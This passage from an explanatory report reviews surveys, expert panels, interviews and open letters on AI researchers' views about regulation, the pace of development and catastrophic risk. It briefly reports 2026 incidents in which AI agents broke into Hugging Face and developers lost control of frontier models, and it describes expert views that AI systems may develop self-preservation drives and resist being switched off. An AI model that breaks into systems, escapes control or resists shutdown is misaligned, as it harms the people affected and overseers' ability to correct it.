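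Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how many of their peers would agree with each statement. On regulation the guesses were accurate on average, but 31% of respondents expected agreement to be below 20%, less than half its real level. Any who favoured regulation themselves thought they were in a small minority, and people in that position often keep quiet. A later rise in public support among NLP researchers could therefore be partly due to supporters learning that many of their peers agreed with them.

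### Safeguards now, regulation later

A second survey also happened to find 41% of AI researchers in favour of regulation. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) surveyed 582 researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024 about AI systems that might have subjective experience, meaning that they could perceive and feel things from their own point of view. The researchers had published in 2022 at the same six venues that AI Impacts uses. Of the 9,407 people who received invitations, 6.2% took part, and they were paid $50 each. The invitation revealed nothing about the topic except that it concerned AI.

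Each respondent rated seven randomly chosen statements from a set of 14 about what developers and governments should do and the risks and benefits of such systems. The scale ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), with a separate "I don't know" option. Researchers' mean rating was 0.79 for the statement that developers should begin implementing safeguards now, and −0.09 for the statement that governments should regulate immediately.

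Respondents were divided on immediate regulation, with 41% agreeing and 40% disagreeing. Only about a fifth took neither side, so the mean of −0.09 mainly reflects disagreement rather than indifference. More respondents, 68%, agreed with safeguards.

Much of the resistance to regulation seems to have been about timing. Most researchers (78%) rejected the idea that governments should never regulate AI with subjective experience, while 40% opposed regulating it immediately. If the random groups who saw the two statements held similar views, between 18% and 40% of researchers opposed immediate regulation without ruling it out for good. Outright bans were much less popular, and 66% of researchers disagreed with them.

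Their reluctance to regulate at once is understandable given their forecasts. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that any AI system had subjective experience in 2024, a 25% chance that one would by 2034, and a 70% chance by 2100. A law passed in 2024 would have governed something that most respondents thought did not exist. Laws on frontier AI govern models that companies already sell, so a person could consistently support them while opposing an immediate law on AI with subjective experience.

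The two statements differ in what would be done as well as who would do it, so the gap between 0.79 and −0.09 is not a measure of distrust of government. The safeguards statement also did not specify which risks it meant or who would bear them, as Dreksler and colleagues point out, and this makes it hard to oppose. More of the public also supported safeguards (85%) than immediate regulation (66%), so the preference is not limited to people who build AI.

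The two 41% figures are not directly comparable, because Michael and colleagues offered no middle option and counted only respondents who took a side. Calculated that way, the 2024 result would be 41 / (41 + 40), or 51%, which would turn a minority for regulation into a bare majority. This conversion is rough, because nobody knows how the undecided respondents would have split if the survey had forced them to choose.

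### Too far or not far enough

In a study published in April 2025, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 1,013 people it described as AI experts and members of the American public whether they worried more that government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. According to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the experts were more optimistic about AI than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation.

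That is probably a better guide to views on AI law than either 41%, since it concerns AI in general rather than an exotic subject. But an answer of "not far enough" depends on both what people want and what they expect the government to do. Someone who wants only a modest disclosure law, and expects the government to pass nothing, will give the same answer as someone who wants licensing and expects disclosure. A change of government could also change the result even if people still wanted the same rules. If Pew's experts had expected strict laws, more of them might have worried that regulation would go too far.

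Pew's finding also doesn't show that experts moved towards regulation between 2022 and 2025, because Pew questioned a different population about a broader subject. Nobody can tell how its experts would have answered the NLP statement.

Optimism about AI is more compatible with support for rules than public debate suggests, because many scientists who expect high benefits also see high risks. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 21% saw AI as mainly positive.

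### What 4,260 researchers thought about responsibility and speed

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) ran the largest survey of AI researchers that is not part of a repeated series. They invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who had posted AI papers to a preprint repository between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, in English only, and respondents were not paid. The published response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey. About 5.3% finished it, and the team analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited.

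The list is broader than AI Impacts' list. It includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, though 75% of respondents said their job mostly involved AI. About 77% worked at universities or research organisations.

UCL asked respondents whether they agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". Four in ten disagreed and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, which leaves about three in ten who took neither side. The result doesn't show that 40% wanted to slow down, because researchers who were content with the current speed, or who thought quality mattered more than haste, could also disagree with the statement.

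Researchers who considered artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) inevitable were much more likely to want rapid development. They were also more likely to name existential risk or the control of AI as their main worry (5%, against 1% of other researchers). Believing that powerful AI is coming appears to make some researchers impatient and others afraid, so if rapid progress spreads that belief, average support for restraint could rise or fall.

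Two thirds of the researchers agreed that those who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects in the world. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, who had expected developers to blame users. But "responsible" can mean legally liable or only morally answerable, and only legal liability would need a law. The team's full report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), also lists a disagreement between researchers and the public over who should be responsible for the safe use of AI.

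Almost all respondents thought it important that regulators consider how AI affects different groups of people. This shows goodwill towards existing regulators, or at least no wish for them to ignore inequality. But the statement is easy to accept, so agreement with it is weak evidence of how much power respondents think regulators should have.

Among specific restrictions, support was clearest for limits on training data. Only a quarter of researchers would let AI companies train models on any publicly available text or images. More than 65% wanted some constraint, and 47% of academics would require the creator's explicit permission, as would 43% of industry researchers, whose employers would bear the cost. Among the British public, 37% would require explicit permission, but a quarter answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. Excluding those answers, roughly half of each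 group would require it.

Other results suggest that researchers do not want tighter control of AI in every respect. Most wanted advanced models to be open source, although the questionnaire did not define the term. Developers cannot recall or shut down a model once they have published it for anyone to download, which makes several of the stricter safeguards difficult to apply. A majority also said that the technology industry had too large a role in setting research priorities, so many of those who favored open source presumably also wanted to reduce the influence of large firms.

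### Why only 3% named extinction

The most quoted result from the UCL survey is that 3% of researchers worry most about existential risk. The team asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, well behind malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

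Five months later, in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, researchers on average put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at about 18%, Portfolio reports. These results can both be accurate, because people asked for their chief worry must choose one danger over the others, while people asked for a probability can rate each danger separately. If 100 researchers all gave catastrophe a 10% chance and a flood of AI-made misinformation a 95% chance, all 100 might name misinformation as their chief worry and none would name extinction.

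In answer to an open question in UCL's survey, only 1.6% of respondents named the speed of AI development as their main worry. Yet about 40% of the same sample rejected developing AI as quickly as possible. Someone who saw only the answers to the open question would have concluded that researchers hardly cared about pace.

The figure is also lower because the team put other worries in separate categories: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). AI Impacts, by contrast, asked about extinction and disempowerment in a single question. One response in UCL's safety category warned that AGI was approaching and "we are not ready". Adding all five UCL categories gives 12%, which is an upper limit because one answer could fall into as many as three categories and some of these worries did not concern catastrophe. Karanam, who did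 most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

Prompting also affects the answers. AI Impacts describes a catastrophe and asks for a number, and someone who had never thought about extinction may type 5% or 10% to be polite. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this approach treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and they note that the organisation behind it has a special interest in existential risk. Their objection is a good reason not to read the 18% as a forecast. But the 3% is still a poor measure of how many researchers take extinction seriously, because UCL allowed each person only one worry.

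For policy, the open question is useful mainly as a guide to researchers' priorities. Those who think first of fraudsters, propagandists and careless users would probably begin with rules on how people use AI, but might still accept rules on frontier development if someone proposed them. About 4% of the answers concerned regulation itself, but that category combined fears of too little regulation with fears of too much. The example O'Donovan and colleagues give is a complaint about "poorly thought out policy making".

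### The Cybernews survey of October 2026

All the surveys described so far came before the incidents of 2026. Cybernews, a computer security website, surveyed 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, a few months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. All had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints. The Romanian technology site Playtech.ro reported in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* that 39.2% said the development of frontier AI should slow down, 15.7% supported a temporary halt, and 25.5% would keep the current pace.

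Together, the first two groups make up 54.9%. The percentages are consistent with a total of 102 answers, so the headline finding that more than half of researchers favour slowing or stopping is based on 56 people.

Even if Cybernews had picked those people at random from all AI researchers, chance alone would leave a wide margin. For a share p in a random sample of n people, the 95% margin of error is

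margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 54.9% of a random sample of 102 people wanted to slow down, the margin of error would be 9.7 percentage points. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 65%, so the result would not establish that a majority wanted to slow down.

How Cybernews found its participants matters more. Playtech.ro describes who they were but doesn't report how they were recruited or what the response rate was, and the margin of error covers only chance variation in a random sample. If researchers who wanted a slowdown were about a fifth more likely to take part than the rest, the true share would be below half. A publication that invites people to discuss the dangers of AI, in a month full of news about those dangers, could easily produce a difference of that size.

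The 55% is 21 points above AI Impacts' figure for December 2024, when 34% preferred slower progress. Sampling error alone would rarely produce so large a gap, but the gap doesn't establish a rise, because respondents answered differently worded questions about pace.

| Survey | What respondents judged | Slower or halted | Current pace | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCL, June–July 2024 | Whether AI "should be developed as quickly as possible" | about 40% disagreed | – | 29% agreed |
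| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Which rate of global AI progress would make them most optimistic | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | What should happen to the pace of frontier AI development | 55% | 25.5% | – |

AI Impacts asked about AI progress worldwide, which includes medical imaging and weather forecasting, while Cybernews asked only about the most advanced systems. A researcher can want faster progress in medical AI but slower progress at the frontier. Cybernews also let people choose a temporary halt, which AI Impacts did not offer. There is also no evidence that the 103 Cybernews respondents resemble the authors who answered AI Impacts. If people who wanted a slowdown were 2.4 times as likely as others to join the Cybernews survey, a true share of 34% would have appeared as 55%, even if opinion had not changed.

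Views may well have shifted after the summer's break-ins, and the Cybernews result is consistent with that, but an eager group of volunteers could have produced the same result without any shift. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) presents the survey as a sign that unease about the pace of AI is "no longer confined" to a small group of safety campaigners. The older surveys are better evidence of how widespread the unease is, and they suggest it had already spread beyond that group by 2023, when about a third of AI Impacts' 2,778 respondents preferred slower progress.

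The other Cybernews answers are less one-sided than the headline. Of the respondents, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 29% expected it to be bad. Asked for the greatest danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose deliberate misuse by people, 28.2% chose structural effects such as the concentration of power, and 20.4% chose misaligned AI, which pursues aims its makers did not intend. However, 64% thought it at least somewhat plausible that a system capable of recursive self-improvement would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Far more people accepted a danger as real than ranked it first, as at UCL.

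### Foreign policy and security specialists

Two surveys from 2026 covered people who know more about states and institutions than about machine learning. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expected by 2035. More than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% thought domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep up with AI. Someone who forecasts such failures may want stronger regulators or may have given up on them.

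The Institute for Security and Technology, another think tank, surveyed 111 national security specialists between 30 April and 15 July 2026. In its report, *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), the institute says it wanted the views of practitioners, not researchers or the public. It discloses that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the project.

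The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* found that 61% of these specialists judged the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe to be at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. This suggests serious doubts about racing ahead among people who might be expected to put competition with China before caution, though it doesn't show what law or treaty they would prefer. The lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said many respondents had revised their predictions in the preceding months. She also said that the incidents in which developers lost control of frontier models all came after the survey had closed, and that she was sure they would have influenced the results.

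## Interviews and panels of specialists

In August and September 2025, 20 of 25 AI researchers told interviewers that automating AI research was among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on the interviews, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and the other five worked at nonprofits or elsewhere in industry.

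That 80% isn't representative of AI researchers in general. The team invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. Seven of them had written about subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight came from related conference workshops, and ten came through the team's contacts or other participants' recommendations. People who choose to study a danger usually think it matters. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave than for the percentage.

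Eighteen participants thought automated research would amplify other dangers by making AI better at everything. Seventeen feared that AI would advance faster than regulators and other institutions could respond. Many of them were worried without expecting a runaway process. Sixteen participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth, including at least 11 of the 20 who ranked automated research among the worst risks. These counts are approximate because Field identified the themes alone and Claude sorted participants into categories for the charts.

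### How laboratory and academic researchers differed

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, starting with better coding. Academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because people can rarely recognise such an idea in advance.

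All the interviewees from frontier companies reported regular discussions of recursive self-improvement at work, and some said their leaders encouraged them. Another PhD student said that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, and a laboratory researcher thought academics feared for their funding.

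Participants explained the divide in several ways. One former laboratory researcher said that insiders had watched the progress and had seen earlier arguments about its limits fail. Others noted that believers tend to leave universities for the laboratories. Sceptics added that companies have an incentive to exaggerate because they answer to investors. Academics would probably change their minds on seeing the same data if first-hand experience is the main cause of the divide, but they might not if the main cause is recruitment. Former employees could help to distinguish between these explanations, since they have seen the data but are no longer paid by the companies. Only four took part, and their views on the path to automation were mixed.

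METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic partly supports both positions. METR judged that AI assistance had caused most of the company's speed-up, which fits what the laboratory researchers expected. It also found limits on AI's autonomous work that are close to the difficulties the academics had identified.

Field and colleagues also asked participants what evidence would change their minds, and 22 of the 25 transcripts contain answers or suggested milestones. A professor wanted to see a model write 10,000 lines of code without an error. A nonprofit researcher proposed a tenfold gain in AI researchers' productivity, measured inside a frontier company. Some Anthropic staff had passed that mark by November 2026, but only by their own estimates. Such answers are valuable because they set a standard in advance, and a second interview with the same 25 people could show whether they kept to it.

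### Red lines and mandatory reporting

The interviewers asked about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a large response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. Participants were split, and even supporters expected practical problems. A precise limit, such as a benchmark score, may not track the actual danger, while a vague one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure. One laboratory researcher thought verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". Another wanted rules that could change over time, because any threshold fixed today might later look silly and block useful work. A former laboratory researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This is partly praise, because a crude rule is hard to bend.

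Many of those who doubted red lines preferred transparency. They proposed mandatory reports on how far companies had automated AI research, and more outside scrutiny of the models that companies use internally. According to the paper's abstract, "almost all" participants supported transparency, but according to the text, only five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds. Both could be true, because a person can favour reporting rules without preferring them to red lines. The standard questions didn't mention transparency, so some of the five raised it themselves.

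A legal duty to report is a form of regulation, so these sceptics did not reject all regulation. But the participants quoted as opposing red lines all worked at nonprofits or were current or former laboratory researchers, so the interviews are much weaker evidence of which rules academics would accept.

The case for reporting rules also depends on where companies will use their best models. Of the 20 participants with a clear expectation, ten thought companies would keep models capable of AI research to themselves, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government action. The most common reason given for secrecy was that a released model would help competitors. A duty to report internal use would cover models that a company never releases, which a law that applies only on release would miss.

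### Whether unfamiliarity explains low concern

Before the interviews, Field surveyed 111 AI professionals to find out why experts disagree so widely about catastrophe (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). They were about 10% of the people he invited, most of whom had published at NeurIPS. About two thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the study.

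Respondents rated nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The tool group also wanted AGI sooner than the agent group did.

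In the survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. Agreeing with either statement does not show that a respondent supports a law.

Many respondents didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. Field found that 63% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. The term refers to the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. For "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than people, the figure was 58%. The abstract wrongly states that 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. That is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

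Experts who knew the terms were more worried, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), among others, has since repeated this suggestion as an established result. But the same pattern would appear if people who were already worried went looking for the arguments.

The link is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, which means that it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The few safety researchers in the sample could have produced most of this. If familiarity and belief were unrelated within each group, a difference between safety researchers and everyone else would still create a correlation of this size:

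size of correlation = p(1 − p) × gap in familiarity × gap in belief

Here p is the safety researchers' share of the sample, and both gaps are in standard deviations. Safety researchers rated the "overstated" claim 1.57 on average, against about 3.3 for everyone else, a gap of 1.4 standard deviations. With p at 0.093, a familiarity gap of 1.9 standard deviations would account for the whole −0.23. That gap is large but plausible, since safety researchers study the subject full time and most of the sample had, at best, heard the term. Safety researchers probably learned the term because they were already concerned enough to enter the field.

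Field also ran an experiment to test more directly whether exposure changes minds. He randomly assigned respondents to read either one of three passages warning about powerful technology or a news article on AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but no passage had a statistically significant effect. This is weak evidence against the unfamiliarity explanation, because the reading took under five minutes and only 87 people continued past it. With about 22 people per group, the experiment would probably have missed an effect smaller than half a point on the five-point scale.

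Unfamiliarity with particular arguments may still affect people's views. Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% believed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Some of the 41% may never have considered that a system with a goal could have a reason to resist being turned off. But the survey doesn't show that teaching them this argument would persuade them.

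### A panel that questions the same people again

The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute asks participants new questions every month and repeats some old ones.

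Experts and superforecasters twice forecast how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in April and May 2026, and superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The comparison covers only the 264 people who answered both times, so a change in membership cannot explain the rise.

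A survey that drew a new sample for each wave would have found the same small increase but missed most of the changes in individual forecasts. Between the two waves, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. The rest changed by one level or less, although METR's longest time horizon more than quadrupled over roughly the same period.

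In the spring 2026 wave, the institute also asked experts about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a top-10% professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, a median year of 2050 for that agreement. Together these answers imply about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050. The question was new, so the answers can't show whether anyone's timeline had shortened.

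Panelists have often underestimated short-term progress. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score shortly after the survey wave closed. A commenter replied that the score meant solving five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had solved three between them. In the panel's first report, the median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If the proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026 holds up, this happened little more than a year later.

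Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts in the panel's first three waves. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. This seems to conflict with the divide that Field and colleagues found. But only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked at one of five leading AI companies, so the industry average could hide a different view among staff at those companies.

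### Forecasts of catastrophe and of government action

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Experts who see faster progress may therefore become more worried without changing their minds about how dangerous advanced AI would be. An expert who accepts both figures and ignores the scenarios in between would raise their estimated chance of catastrophe from 3.6% to 5.2% if their estimated chance of rapid progress rose from 20% to 40%.

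In the question closest to policy, panelists forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030, but supporters and opponents of such restrictions could give the same forecast. None of the questions that the institute highlighted from its 2026 waves was about which rules panelists wanted. In their written reasons, though, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time for policy to adapt, a worry that 17 of Field's 25 interviewees had raised.

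MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a separate panel's estimates for 24 types of risk. The panel used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers in light of the group's (University of Queensland, 2026). The experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 5% for every type, even if organisations and governments adopted pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards. Peter Slattery of MIT FutureTech said that laws and treaties "may become necessary" because competition discourages laboratories and governments from slowing down. This was his own conclusion, and the estimates do not show how many panelists would agree.

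### Vote shares reported as probabilities

LEAP's first report originally claimed that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of progress. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed that these are different quantities. Let p be the chance that progress is rapid, a the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it is, and b the share who would choose it if it isn't. Then

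expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose someone thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If they expect 90% of panelists to recognise it when it has happened, and 15% to think it has happened when it hasn't, they should answer 30%, which is 1.5 times the probability they believe.

The institute corrected its report, which now describes the 23% as the share of panelists expected to choose "rapid". It defended the original question, arguing that researchers can later score a forecast of the panel's vote, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was rapid. It also argued that the error had little effect on its main findings, and titotal accepted that the problem affected one of 18 questions. However, the correction cannot fix the answers, because at least one panelist admitted misreading the question and others probably did too. Another critic objected that even the "slow" scenario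 included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, which may have led people to expect more progress.

The 2026 AGI question avoids part of this problem because experts answer it with a probability. But their answers still depend on what they think the panel will agree to, so an expert who expects colleagues to keep denying that AGI has arrived would give a later date.

### AI safety leaders in February 2026

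The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed attendees in February 2026. The published results cover 59 people who agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. They gave even odds of AGI by 2033, with AGI defined as AI that can do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

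The meeting attracts people who already take such dangers seriously, so the 25% is weak evidence of expert opinion in general. It also comes from a single survey, so it can't show change. The answers on priorities are more informative because they show disagreement among people who share the basic concern. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, though those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more and those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less.

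Respondents favoured advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the US as the fields most in need of significantly more money or staff. Only 15% chose technical safety research. This suggests that many thought institutions were the more neglected problem, but the survey had no question about which laws they wanted. One respondent would have added a slowdown or pause as a separate category and given it much more support. In memos for the meeting, many attendees argued that voluntary safety commitments needed stronger governance and independent oversight.

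Those memos prompted the main objection to the survey. A critic argued that the organisers had invited people who largely shared one outlook, recommended memos by prominent figures that urged more work on human takeover, and then reported that safety leaders agreed. An organiser conceded that the invitees largely shared one outlook, but replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them, though the organiser didn't have full data on this. Comparing answers submitted before and after the memos circulated would show how much the memos mattered. Until someone does that, the result on human takeover is more doubtful than the 25% figure, because the memos argued directly for more work on human takeover.

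A second critic thought the meeting had too few people from several schools of thought, including campaigners for a pause. An attendee estimated that about half of the schools on the critic's list were decently represented. If few campaigners attended, the survey probably understates support for a pause among safety advocates as a whole.

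## Open letters and joint statements, 2015 to 2026

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, one of computing's highest honours, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. In January 2015 all three signed an open letter calling for more research into keeping AI safe and beneficial. In October 2026 Hinton and Bengio, but not LeCun, signed a letter calling for an international body to oversee how developers contain dangerous models. The table lists these two texts and six others that experts signed or wrote in between.

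Several of the counts kept rising after publication. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the launch figure for the July 2026 letter, and the letter's own website gives the later one. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* gives the later figure for the October 2025 statement, and *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), from the Greek technology site InfoCom, gives the one for the October 2026 letter.

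| Date | Text | Addressed to | What it called for | Condition or limit | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Research priorities letter | AI researchers | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | None | Over 8,000 in time |
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Developers and researchers | 23 principles, including no cutting corners on safety in a race | None | Over 1,200 AI and robotics researchers, plus others |
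| March 2023 | Pause letter | All AI laboratories, then governments | A halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months; public, verifiable and covering all key developers | Over 50,000 sign-ups, about 33,000 after checks |
| May 2023 | Statement on extinction risk | Nobody in particular | Treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | None | Over 350 at launch |
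| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Nobody in particular | A ban on developing superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Over 700 at launch, later over 1,500 |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | US government | Support for an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development | No trigger for using the tools | 1,134 at launch, 1,386 by 19 September |
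| September 2026 | Paper on an intelligence explosion | Policymakers, including heads of government | Oversight of automated AI research, ways to limit it, and emergency plans | Some limits only "if needed" | 22 authors |
| October 2026 | Containment letter | Organisations that build, test or run AI capable of cyberattacks | Disconnection from the internet, an international standards body, and compulsory incident reports | Disconnection is the initial default | About 400 at launch, 499 by 19 October |

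Signatories in March 2023 wanted an immediate halt, but those in July 2026 wanted only the means to slow down, so the demands did not become steadily stricter. The later texts had far more support from people who run frontier laboratories, and the last two were more specific about what governments should do.

The Future of Life Institute played a large part in half of the documents on the list. It published the 2015 letter, the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, and it hosted the conference that produced the Asilomar principles. The move from calling for research to calling for a ban therefore mainly shows how the institute's own aims changed. It is evidence of experts' views only to the extent that they were willing to sign.

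### From research to a ban

The 2015 open letter recommended research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do", and signing it did not require support for any law. Its signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Elon Musk and the three Turing laureates. AI Impacts began measuring the same mild preference a year later, when 49% of the researchers it surveyed wanted safety research to have more priority.

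The Asilomar principles came out of a meeting in California, where the organisers kept a principle only if at least 90% of the attendees agreed with it. The text is unusual among joint statements because it records how many people considered each point as well as how many accepted it, although the organisers chose whom to invite. Under one principle, systems designed to improve themselves recursively should be subject to "strict safety and control measures". Prominent researchers therefore agreed that recursive self-improvement needed special treatment nine years before laboratories began to publish figures on it, but they did not specify who would enforce the measures.

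The pause letter was the first of the eight to propose that governments step in. It called on governments to impose a halt if laboratories did not quickly agree to one, and it called for new regulators, audits and legal liability for harm. Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell signed, alongside Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, but the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. The list of names didn't explain what the signatories feared, so two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), interviewed early signatories for *Why They're Worried*.

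Two months later, all three of those chief executives and Hinton signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, a single 22-word sentence that committed nobody to any rule. The signatures are good evidence that the heads of the leading laboratories were willing to name extinction as a serious risk in 2023, but they do not show what government regulation those executives would accept.

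Fewer company leaders supported the more demanding statements of the next two years. In October 2023, Bengio, Gary Marcus and Luke Muehlhauser, a member of Anthropic's board, joined a call for a treaty, according to the press release *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (PRWeb, 2023). The treaty would set global limits on the computing power used to train a model and create a commission to check compliance. In September 2024, Hinton, Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao backed a proposal for global funds to pay for independent safety research and verification, Fortune (2024) reported.

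A year after that, more than 200 people asked governments to agree on binding "red lines" by the end of 2026. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late*, pointed out that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Musk had all backed earlier statements but not this call for binding rules. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* found that many of the signatories had already signed a statement on the same subject the year before.

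The superintelligence statement of October 2025 was also signed by people outside AI research, including the right-wing commentator Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Signatories interpreted it differently. The text calls for a "prohibition", but The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported that Russell said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. On his reading, it resembles licensing with a very high bar. Someone who doubts that scientists will ever agree that superintelligence is safe could sign the same text in support of a permanent ban.

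### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill that experts had to take sides on in 2024, was the clearest test of what they would accept in law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it that February as the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 computing operations, along with costly modified versions of them. No model released at the time was known to be that large.

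The bill was concerned with "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Developers would have had to:

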